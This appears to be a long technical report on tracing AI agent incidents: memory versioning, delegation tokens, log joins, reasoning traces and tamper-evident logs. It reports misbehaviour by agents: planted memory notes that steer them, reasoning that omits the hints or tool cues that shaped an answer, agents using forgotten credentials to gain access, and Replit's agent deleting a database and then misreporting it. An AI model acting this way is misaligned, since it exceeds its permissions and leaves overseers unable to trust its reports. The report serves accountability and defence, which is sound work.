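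A store can also treat a note differently over time even if the note's text stays the same. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that keeps all its state in append-only files and gives each fact a confidence score. The system calculates the score when the agent reads the fact, and by default the score halves every 30 days. A fact that starts at 0.80 on day 1 has a score of 0.76 on day 3 and 0.66 on day 9. If a harness loaded only facts above 0.70, the agent would have seen this one on day 3, but an investigator who used the current date on day 9 would find it too weak to load.

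### Logging what the agent read

Restoring the memory to day 3 shows only that the agent could have read the note. To show whether it did, the shop needs a log of memory reads, including searches that returned nothing, that records the time, the run, the search, and the ID and version of each note returned. Request capture preserves the text of the notes that reached the model, but it may not show their versions or what the search left out.

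If nobody logged the reads, an investigator can restore the store and run the search again, as Tan, Yao and colleagues suggest in *MemAudit* (2026). This requires the same search method as well as the same notes, and a search through a store's full history may return different results. Niksarli and Baheti's tool for searching past states retrieves the 100 closest matches among all versions, then discards those outside the requested period. On eight questions that involved dates, the ordinary search found the right memory among its first ten results five times and the dated search three times, a loss they attribute to old versions crowding out the answer. The test was very small, and it measured whether the search could answer the questions, not whether it could reproduce an earlier search. To reproduce one, an investigator would do better to rebuild the index from only the notes that were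 current at the time.

The session's event stream records reads from Anthropic's memory store as ordinary file tool calls. An investigator can identify them by the folder's path, though a single command that searches the whole folder may return lines from many notes.

A read log also helps the shop limit the damage. Once the investigator knows the note from day 1 was wrong, they can use the log to find every other run that loaded it before day 5, and the shop can check those refunds too. For this reason, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that every action should link to the records that justified it.

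Tan and colleagues tested how well an investigator can find planted notes after the harm has appeared. Their method reruns the harmful request without each of the retrieved notes in turn, and looks for notes that contradict others on similar subjects. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, where a fifth of the notes were planted, the attack succeeded 70% of the time before the audit and never after they removed the suspected notes. Removing the same number of notes at random left the success rate at 74%. With DeepSeek's model, 10% of the attacks still worked after the audit. The method examines only the notes currently in memory. In the shop's case, the note that caused the refund is gone by day 9, so an investigator would have to restore the memory first.

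### Where a note came from

The content of a note often comes from someone other than the session that wrote it. A session may have written "Refund this customer's orders in full" because a manager said so, because the customer asked, or because the agent inferred it from the complaint. An investigator needs to know which, since only the manager could authorise the refunds.

Islam and colleagues record the source of every fact, including the identifier of each message that stated it, and rank the sources. Statements by users, tool results and code changes outrank documents, which outrank the agent's own statements. In their worked example, a user tells the agent on day 1 that a payments service uses version 14 of the database program PostgreSQL. On day 3 an old project document gives version 12, which the system files as disputed and never shows to the model. On day 9 the log of an upgrade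 gives version 16, which replaces 14. If the system is asked on day 10 which version the service used on day 6, it still returns version 14.

Reorganising an agent's notes can remove the limits their source placed on them. A manager may have written, "Refund this delivery in full, just this once", and a program that merges notes may shorten it to "Refund this customer in full". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found notes losing such limits in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. When the researchers stored each note with a label stating its authority, the resulting unauthorised actions stopped. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that every write and every merge record the identifiers and hashes of the passages it drew on. They say the shop must also keep the conversations containing those passages for as long as it keeps the note, because the identifiers are useless without them.

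That advice conflicts with requests to forget. In an example from Islam and colleagues, a user asks the agent on day 12 to forget the database, and the system erases every current and past value, leaving only a marker that something was there. They warn that this does not erase older snapshots or run logs, which a company would have to clear separately. Until the company clears them, those copies may be the only evidence of what the agent remembered. Anthropic lets a developer remove the text of an old version and keep the record of who wrote it and when. This also removes the text's hash, so an investigator can't use it to check a guess at the wording.

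### How much research there is on auditing and rollback

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of memory they dealt with. A work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

None of the 435 works reported how often a system recovered after its memory had been corrupted, or what resources the recovery took. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates rather than a census. They aimed most of their searches at neglected subjects such as rollback and deletion, so these subjects could make up an even smaller share of the research than the counts indicate. However, the share of works that dealt with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

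Islam and colleagues tested whether an agent answers questions better when its memory stores facts with their dates and sources. In simulated coding projects where facts changed and users asked the agent to forget things, a version of their system that also searches old messages answered 91.1% of questions correctly on held-back test data. An agent that received the entire history with each question answered 83.3% correctly. The researchers wrote the simulation themselves. On a subset of an outside test, LongMemEval, both approaches scored 74.8%, although Islam's system sent the model only 1% as much text.

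Su and colleagues tested rollback by giving an agent a long conversation, asking it in ordinary words to return to an earlier point, and then asking it questions that it should answer as if nothing later had happened. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, three small models scored between 31% and 39% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when software restored the old memory. The models scored below 3% when the researchers left the memory as it was and only told them to go back. An investigator who wants to rerun the agent as it was on day 3 should therefore restore its memory rather than tell it to disregard what came later.

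When the software chose a version from a description, its first choice was exactly right in only 20.5% of cases on LoCoMo. For a second collection, the paper reports this rate as 33.4% in its table and 39.4% in its text. An investigator usually knows when the failure happened and can use that time to select the version instead.

Restoring an agent's memory does not reverse a refund the agent has already issued. Of the 27 works on rollback that Ding and colleagues reviewed, some restore only the agent's own records and others undo a half-finished task. They found that systems able to reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a completed payment, are rarer still.

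## How are actions and their outside effects traced to an identity and a credential?

An investigator who wants to know who made the 900-euro refund should start with the payment company's log, because the refund happened in that company's books. The shop's harness did not write that log, so a fault in the harness can't have distorted it. But the payment company can only log what reached it with the request. Its entry might consist of a time, an amount, the word "accepted" and the last four characters of the shop's key. Such an entry doesn't identify the ticket, the run or the prompt, or show that the request came from an AI agent.

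### Four ways to give an agent access

How much the entry reveals depends largely on which credential the shop gave its agent.

| The agent uses | The outside log shows | The outside log hides |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's own login | The employee | Whether the employee or the agent acted |
| A key that several programs share | The key | Which program acted, and for whom |
| An account of its own | The agent | Which run acted, and who asked for it |
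| A short-lived token for one run | The token and, in some systems, the agent and the person it acts for | What the model had in its context |

According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards institute NIST, people have quickly got into the habit of sharing their passwords with agents. Running an agent on an employee's computer under her user account has much the same effect, because outside services then log its actions as hers. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that person denies it. If an employee denies making a refund, for example, the payment company's log can't show whether she or her agent made it.

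A shared key is worse in one respect, because it doesn't identify a person. Anyone with a copy can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the harness puts the key in a tool call's arguments and the shop records them in the agent's trace, everyone who can read the trace can make refunds. The harness should therefore record an identifier for the key, such as its last four characters, and never the key itself.

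NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the user or system that operates it. A separate account would distinguish the agent's refund from one by the finance department's script. But if the agent handles twenty tickets at once, all twenty runs use the same account. The shop can trace a refund to a single run if it issues each run a token that expires after a few minutes and records which run received it, and if the payment company logs the token's identifier.

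Even then, the log proves only that somebody presented the token. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol in which the sender must also prove that it has a secret key, so a thief who copied only the token from a log could not use it.

### How one token can identify two parties

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use another service with limited permissions, without having the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it by defining how a program swaps one token for another. The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the employee, so the payment company can't tell the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the token identifies both the agent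 and the employee it acts for.

Suppose an employee called Maria assigns the refund ticket to the agent. A delegated refund would work like this:

1. Maria signs in, and the shop's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, creates a token that identifies her. A field called `may_act` can list the refund agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The harness obtains a second token, which identifies the agent.
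3. Before the refund, the harness sends both tokens to the authorization server. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the permission it needs.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and the shop's rules, then issues a new token for the payment company.
5. The harness sends the new token to the payment company with the refund request.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
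{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "scope": "refunds",
  "exp": 1790863560,
  "jti": "t-8841"
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. `sub` (the subject) is Maria, and `act` (the actor) is the agent. `exp` is the time the token expires, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, which here is 14:06 UTC on 1 October 2026. `jti` is the token's own identifier. The payment company could now write a much more useful audit line:

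```
2026-10-01T14:02:09Z  refund  900.00 EUR  accepted
subject=maria@shop.example  actor=refund-agent  token=t-8841
```

This line shows the investigator that the agent made the refund with authority Maria had given it. The investigator can then look up `t-8841` in the shop's record of issued tokens to find the run.

The exchange does not guarantee such a line. If the harness sends only Maria's token, delegation is impossible under the standard, and the new token lets the agent impersonate her. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new one will identify both parties. Jones and colleagues also allow tokens that identify the user only by a pseudonym, for privacy, so the investigator may need the shop to match the pseudonym to a person.

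Under the standard, the exchange is a one-time event that does not tightly link the old tokens to the new one. Cancelling Maria's login after an incident therefore may not cancel the agent's token, which can keep working until it expires. The authorization server's log may be the only record of the link between the two, so the shop has to keep that log too.

Maria's address in the token also doesn't prove that she agreed to pay 900 euros, because the permission `refunds` doesn't specify an amount. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more specific permissions and could limit the token to 90 euros. If the harness had asked Maria to confirm the payment, the shop would also have a record of her approval. But NIST warns that agents that ask too often condition people to click "allow" without thinking.

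If a new ticket starts the agent automatically, without a request from an employee like Maria, the agent may act under its own identity. Putting an employee's name in the subject field anyway would make the log look complete while pointing to someone who knew nothing about the refund.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

RFC 8693, an established standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), predates the current generation of agents, and two IETF drafts try to fill gaps in it. In one of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent an actor in a token, so companies invent their own. The draft separates three identities that are easy to confuse in an audit line: `client_id` for the registered software, `sub` for whoever gave the authority, and `act.sub` for whoever is using it.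 In the shop, these could be the support software, Maria and the refund agent.

The other draft deals with longer chains. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent to handle payments, and the sub-agent exchanges the token again. RFC 8693 lets the authorization server put one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "maria@shop.example",
"act": { "sub": "payments-subagent",
         "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" } }
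```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the innermost acted first. The payment company must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the refund, but it can still log them for an investigator. However, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over several exchanges. They propose six arrangements, some of which disclose only part of the chain, so a correct log can still omit the agent that started the work. Both documents are drafts, which expire after about six months unless renewed, and companies can't yet rely on other companies to follow them.

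NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to handle delegation, make agents' logs tamper-proof and tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization. It drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

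On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary access and a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It intends to publish a practice guide with working examples, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a November session, still called the demonstration project "planned".

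Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which relies on OAuth and follows the draft of its next version, OAuth 2.1, as Booth and colleagues explain. The protocol's June 2025 version forbids a tool server from passing the token it receives to another service. If the shop's agent reaches the payment company through such a server, the server needs a separate credential there. The payment company may then log the server's credential, in which case the investigator needs the server's log to trace the request back to the agent.

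### Joining two companies' logs

A token identifies the run, but one run can issue several refunds. To match a tool call to its entry in the payment company's log, the investigator needs a value that appears in both.

The harness can create that value. Before each request, it writes an identifier for the run and the call to its log, then sends the same identifier in a field that the payment company stores, such as a payment reference. It should write the log entry first, because otherwise a crash during the request would leave no record of the request in the log. If the harness retries, it should keep the identifier and add an attempt number. Many payment services also won't execute the same payment twice if a request repeats an identifier they have already processed.

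The payment company can also supply an identifier. Many services return a request number with each reply, often in headers that the tool discards before it passes the reply to the model, so the harness has to save that number separately. Companies should use both methods if they can, because the harness won't receive the request number if the connection breaks before the reply arrives, and the service may ignore identifiers from outside.

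Once one request matches, the investigator can also compare the two companies' clocks. Suppose the harness sent the refund at 14:02:02.8 and received the reply at 14:02:03.4, but the payment company logged it at 14:02:09.1. The payment company's clock must be between 5.7 and 6.3 seconds ahead of the harness's. The investigator can subtract about six seconds from the payment company's other entries from around that time, including those without an identifier. Both companies can avoid most of this work by synchronising their clocks and logging in UTC.

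### What an investigator can infer without a join

If the logs have no value in common, the investigator has to match entries by time, amount, credential and network address. This is less reliable when the service is busy. Suppose the shop makes 40 refunds at random times over an eight-hour day, and the clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds either way. The investigator has to search a one-minute window, which contains 0.083 other refunds on average, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−0.083), or about 8%. Matching the amount as well would make a coincidence less likely. But if the finance department's script was issuing two refunds a second at the time, the same window would contain about 120 others.

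An investigator can sometimes use the shop's records to work out by elimination what made the refund. If the script's log shows that it did not run that day, and no other program had the key, the agent probably made the refund. This reasoning fails if the key had leaked, and the investigator may then be able to say only that somebody used the shop's key at about 14:02.

A company affected by another company's agent has less evidence, because it usually has only its own log. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published ten practices for incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, explains that the agencies treat actions resulting from a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. The victim could receive identical requests whether the agent was injected or acted without instruction, so only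 the operator's records could show which had happened. Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### Why "success" does not prove a change

Identifying who made a request does not establish what the request did. A payment company may accept a refund that the customer's bank rejects the next day. A command to delete a customer's rows from a database can succeed when there are no such rows. Some tools return "success" whenever their own code finishes without an error, whatever the outside service replied. A request that times out may still have changed something.

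The harness can check whether an action took effect by reading the relevant state before and after it. For the refund, it queries the payment company for the total refunded on the order before and after the tool call. The harness should do this with its own code, because a model may skip the check if it has concluded that the task is done. If the total was 0 before and 900 after, the money probably moved. But another program could have made the change between the two readings, so the harness also needs the receipt, which is the service's own record of this particular action.

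| Action | Receipt | State to save | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refund number | Total refunded before and after | Only by charging the customer or asking for the money back |
| Email | Message identifier | Full text and recipients | No |
| Overwriting a file | Usually none | Old and new contents | Yes, if it saved the old contents |
| Deleting database rows | Number of rows deleted | The deleted rows | Yes, if it saved them, though later changes may conflict |

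A record of whether the shop can undo an action, and until when, helps people responding to an incident decide what to do first. It also matters when the harness returns an agent to an earlier point in its work because, as Shah and Kathrotia note, removing turns from the conversation doesn't reverse file changes or outgoing requests. They cite research in which the computer's state could be restored from copies saved after each turn that changed files or programs, but not by rewinding the conversation. For actions outside the computer, they cite a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding each action in a queue to be checked before it takes effect.

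Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the record of each action or rollback include identifiers for the matching saved copies of the environment, the transcript and the memory. Those identifiers let an investigator tell whether a recovery restored all three or left, for example, an old transcript beside newer files. They also recommend recording how many times the agent has used an approval. If Maria approved one refund and the harness then rolled back to a point just after her approval, a count of two would show that the agent had paid twice on one approval.

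### Scripts and sub-agents

An agent can cause changes that never appear as tool calls. If the shop asks its agent to compensate 200 customers for a late delivery, the agent may write a script and run it. The trajectory then contains one shell command, and the payment company's log contains 200 refunds. To connect them, the investigator needs the script as it was when it ran, since the agent may have edited or deleted it afterwards. A list of the programs the command started would also help, because the script may have run other programs.

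The harness can give the script a run identifier, but the script may not pass it on. It is more dependable to send all outgoing traffic through a gateway, a program that forwards and logs requests, because the gateway can attach the identifier whichever program made the request. The practices that National Law Review summarises include a monitored gateway that permits connections only to approved addresses, although their main purpose is to contain agents. A short-lived token also helps with scripts that outlast the run. After the token expires, the payment company rejects the script's requests, and any log of the rejections shows that requests were still being sent.

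Sub-agents cause a similar gap. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the add-on was chosen during the run, so an investigator would probably blame B. A nested actor field could show A's role, and the harness could record the choice of add-on. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend checking that a sub-agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that started it.

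None of this helps if the agent uses a credential that nobody gave it. NIST warns that agents with strictly limited permissions may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The outside log would then show, for example, a former employee's account or an old backup program, and a search for the agent's name would find nothing. Shah and Kathrotia list actions through channels that the harness doesn't log as an open problem in their own design.

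### Two cases: cloud audit logs and code commits

Companies that rent computers and storage from a cloud provider usually get an audit log from the provider. A simplified entry from CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, might look like this:

```
eventTime      2026-10-01T14:20:31Z
eventName      DeleteBucket
userIdentity   assumed-role/cleanup-agent/run-318
requestID      7QX2M9
```

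The agent deleted a bucket (a container for stored files) using a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The last part of the identity, `run-318`, is a session name that the harness chose when it took on the role. If the harness uses the run's identifier as the session name, an investigator can find the trajectory directly from the entry, but if it uses the same name every time, the name can't be used to tell its runs apart. Because the name is only a label, the investigator should check it against the request number, which Amazon also returns to the program that made the call.

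CloudTrail logs the deletion of a bucket by default, but it logs the deletion of individual files only if the company has turned that on. Amazon refuses to delete a bucket that still contains files, so the investigator can infer that something emptied this one first. The agent may have done it, or an employee, or an automatic rule that removes old files. If the agent starts a function that runs in Amazon's cloud, CloudTrail records the function's deletions under the function's own role instead of the agent's.

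Most programmers record changes to program code in Git, which stores them in units called commits. Each commit lists the names and email addresses of an author and a committer. Git normally takes these from the computer's settings, so an agent working on Maria's laptop will usually make commits in her name. If her laptop signs commits automatically, they may also carry her digital signature, which proves that her key was used but not who or what used it. Some coding tools add a line to the commit message that lists the agent as a co-author, but anyone can delete that line or add one to a commit that a person wrote.

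The service that hosts the code can provide separate evidence because it records which account uploaded the commit. That account may also be Maria's, so the company should give the agent its own account and signing key. The harness can add the run's identifier to each commit message and save the commit's hash, which Git calculates from the contents, the message and the preceding history. If the saved hash matches the hash of the commit under investigation, the investigator knows that the run produced it.

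Many teams combine several commits into one before adding them to a program's main version, and the combined commit has a new hash. The investigator has to find the original commits, which the team may have deleted, or compare the contents of the files. A commit also doesn't separate the agent's lines from those Maria changed by hand before saving it, but the harness can make it possible to tell them apart by recording each file's contents after the agent's last edit. If the new code goes wrong after an automated system has installed it on the shop's servers, the servers' logs will show that system's account, so the investigator has to trace the installation back to the commit, and then the commit to the agent.

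## What does recorded reasoning show about why an agent acted?

A receipt and a token can show that the shop's agent refunded 900 euros on Maria's authority, but not why it chose that amount. Recorded reasoning might explain the choice. Suppose the text before the tool call reads, "One chair returned. The summary gives 900, which seems high for a chair, but the ticket doesn't dispute it." The model took its figure from the order summary and also wrote down a doubt that no tool record would contain. But the shop may not have this text, and the text may omit what led to the refund.

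### What the providers return

No setting in Anthropic's API returns a Claude model's raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI doesn't expose the reasoning of the models it hosts either, and Google gives developers at most a summary (Google's *Gemini thinking*). DeepSeek's API does return the reasoning as readable text, in a field beside the answer (DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*). A company can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers and keep everything the model generates. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers this for OpenAI's own open-weight models.

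| Source of the model | By default | On request | What an outside investigator can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (recent models) | An empty field and an encrypted block | A summary | The summary, if the shop asked for one |
| OpenAI | Reasoning items without readable text | A summary | The summary, if the shop asked for one |
| Google | The final output and an encrypted block | A summary, sometimes empty | The summary, if there is one |
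| DeepSeek | The reasoning text | – | The text, if the shop saved it |
| Open-weight model on the shop's computers | The reasoning text | – | The text, if the shop saved it |

The shop has to request a summary when it calls the model, before anyone knows that the call will matter. Upgrading the model can also stop the summaries without causing an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, and Claude 4 models returned summaries. When reasoning is on, Claude Opus 4.6 still returns a summary by default, but Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field by default. A shop that switched models without changing its settings would then have blank reasoning records. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes opening the session files that Anthropic's coding agent saves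 on disk and finding a 600-character signature with no reasoning text.

That signature is the encrypted reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts when the harness sends it back with the next request. A company that saves the block therefore keeps an encrypted copy of the reasoning that Anthropic could in principle decrypt but the company's own investigator can't.

Recent Claude models, and OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, receive their reasoning from earlier turns by default, so even an exact copy of a request can include a plan that influenced a later step but that the investigator can't read. Sending the same request from another account may also give the model different input. Reasoning blocks from four recent Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and Anthropic's server drops them without an error when they come from any other account. OpenAI also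 removes reasoning items when the request comes from a different organisation, but its response can list what it removed and why.

### A summary is another model's text

Anthropic has a different model write its summaries and says they preserve the key ideas. The shop can't check this, but it can see how much text the summary replaced, because Anthropic bills for the full reasoning. If the bill shows 3,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 60 words, a passing reference to an old memory note could easily have been left out.

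Readers could also mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for a transcript. In an example from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the summary of a model's work on a quadratic equation is in the first person and includes "My gut tells me to try factoring". Google Cloud calls such summaries abbreviated output.

Some requests produce no reasoning summary. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff acknowledges that the older o3 model sometimes omitted summaries, particularly when the request included tools. Requests from agents nearly always include tools. The reply also mentions an improved process for GPT-5 models.

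Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls about what they have found and will do next. Anthropic describes these as written for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning. If the harness requests summaries, the updates and the reasoning arrive in the same kind of block, with nothing to distinguish them. Under a newer setting, "updates", only the progress updates contain text. An investigator needs to know which setting the harness used before treating a sentence as part of the model's reasoning.

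### Hints that models use without mentioning

Even the full text of an agent's reasoning may leave out what influenced its action. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example by indicating that the user favoured a certain answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of the reasoning does not show that it is complete.

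Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Over 41,832 runs, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

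These percentages depend on who or what judges the cases. Young cites his earlier comparison, in which three automatic methods judged the same 10,276 cases and produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for keeping reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This suggests that an investigator who has only the agent's final message is missing a lot of evidence about what influenced it. Young also takes it to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers, but a keyword search can't establish that, since a text can mention a hint without treating it as a reason.

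The recorded reasoning also may not have produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that they settled on an answer early, then kept generating reasoning. Young also describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task.

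### Information that arrives through a tool

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an agent reading a customer's file than hints in exam questions are. The study gave 15 open-weight models questions without a settled answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was also either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

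The researchers then took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. To exclude answers the model would have given anyway, they used only questions on which the same model had taken no firm position when it was not given the evidence.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views. In a separate test of 11 models, each identified the user's side more than 80% of the time, so the models had not simply missed the evidence.

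Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably work. They compared how often models followed the user's views without saying so, and the gap between the two channels narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

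They also had GPT-5.6-Luna read each transcript and score how far the answer had been tailored, to measure how much the reasoning helps a reader. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of that accuracy came from the context and the answer. Adding the reasoning raised it by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points when the evidence was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the evidence came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 2.0 to 2.7 points in every condition.

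The test used opinions rather than payments or deletions, and a language model judged the reasoning. A second judge reproduced the main pattern but gave higher rates throughout. The result is still a problem for investigators, because an agent gets most of its information through tools. In the shop, a hidden line in a ticket or an old memory note would probably reach the model through a tool, so the reasoning may be least informative about the causes that are hardest to find. OpenAI also reported reduced monitorability in 2026, meaning that a model's reasoning had become less useful for detecting its behaviour.

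### How much silence proves

Suppose an investigator finds a hidden instruction in the ticket and thinks it equally likely that the instruction did or did not cause the refund. If the instruction was the cause, assume the reasoning would mention following it 25% of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints. If it was not the cause, assume a 1% chance of such a mention. The probability that the instruction caused the refund is then

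- 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 96% if the reasoning mentions following it, and
- 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) = 43% if it doesn't.

If an agent's recorded reasoning mentions an influence, that influence almost certainly affected its action. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the probability barely falls from 50% when the model rarely acknowledges its influences, but would fall to 9% for a model that acknowledged 89.9% of them. Investigators rarely know this rate for the model and kind of influence in question. When they have only a summary of the reasoning, the lack of a mention is weaker evidence, because the summariser may have removed it.

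### Asking the agent afterwards

The next morning Maria asks the agent why it refunded the whole order. The harness sends the model a context containing the conversation and her question. The model generates its answer from that text alone, without access to the calculation that produced the refund.

That text may not include the earlier reasoning. Anthropic's older models lose it when the user sends a new message, and OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 don't receive it in later turns by default. According to the Chinese edition of DeepSeek's *thinking mode*, DeepSeek ignores earlier reasoning unless the request includes tools. Without that reasoning, the model has to guess from the transcript, much as an employee would. It will find the 900 in the order summary and can give a plausible account of a misreading, whether or not one occurred.

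Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI normally receive the earlier reasoning, so their explanations can draw on it. They still lose it if Maria opens a new session, and may lose it if the harness has switched to another model. Even with the reasoning, a model may not describe it faithfully. In Young's experiment, the models wrote their answers directly after the reasoning, yet the answers mentioned the hints far less often than the reasoning did. Because those models were answering exam questions rather than explaining themselves on request, the main reason not to rely on later explanations is how providers assemble the model's input.

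Maria's question also becomes part of that input. If she asks whether the old memory note misled the agent, the model can simply repeat that explanation. Asking for the original reasoning may not help, because Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse to reproduce it in an answer.

An explanation the agent gives later can still be a useful lead if it points to a document that the investigator then checks. The shop should log it with its own time and context, separately from the reasoning before the refund. It should not be treated as a record of events. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database and then gave its user a false account.

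### A working rule

Recorded reasoning is good evidence of what text the model generated before it acted. An investigator needs a record from outside the model to support claims about the world, and a comparison between runs to support claims about causes.

| Claim | What the reasoning can support | What the investigator needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced a plan, a figure or a doubt before acting | Enough alone if it is the full text; a summary is weaker | The time and order of the model's responses |
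| The agent made the refund | A stated intention | The tool call and the payment company's receipt |
| A supervisor approved 900 euros | Only that the model produced this claim | The approval record |
| The model had the old note in its context | A strong hint if the reasoning quotes it | The captured request or the log of memory reads |
| The old note caused the refund | A theory worth testing | Repeated runs with and without the note |
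| The old note played no part | Very little, if the reasoning is merely silent | The captured request without the note, or the same repeated runs |

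## How can an investigator tell whether a log is complete and unaltered?

An investigator can use approval records and captured requests to test an agent's stated reasons only if those records are reliable. Suppose the furniture shop's log records the agent requesting a refund of 90 euros at 14:02, but the payment company paid the customer 900 in total. Somebody may have edited the log after the accountant complained. The log may lack an entry for a second refund of 810 euros. Or the entry may have been misleading from the start, because the harness logged the amount in euros and then converted it into the payment company's old credits, at ten to the euro, so it requested 900.

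Each of these faults concerns a different property. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. It is complete if no event is missing, and accurate if every entry was true when written. Accountants already make part of this distinction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an auditing standard that treats whether recorded events happened separately from whether every event was recorded.

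A method that secures one property may not help secure the others. Storage that nobody can alter would preserve wrong figures along with right ones, and a log with an entry for every refund could have the wrong amount in each.

### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each record stores the hash of the record before it. The software calculates a record's own hash from that earlier hash and the record's content:

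*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is the content of record *i* and *H* is the hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, for which the log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". With short invented codes in place of real hashes, the shop's log might contain:

| Record | Content | Hash of the record before | Own hash |
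|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, read ticket 5127 | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 14:02, refunded 900 euros | a41f | 7c20 |
| 3 | 14:03, emailed the customer | 7c20 | e93b |

If someone changes 900 to 90 in record 2, a program that recalculates the chain gets a different hash for that record, say 15d8 instead of 7c20. If the person also replaces record 2's stored hash with 15d8, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still contains 7c20. Replacing 7c20 there would change record 3's hash, and then the hash of every later record. The program can report where the first mismatch occurs.

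But anyone can calculate a hash, so the chain alone can't rule out that someone with full control of the log has replaced all of it. Three additions help with this.

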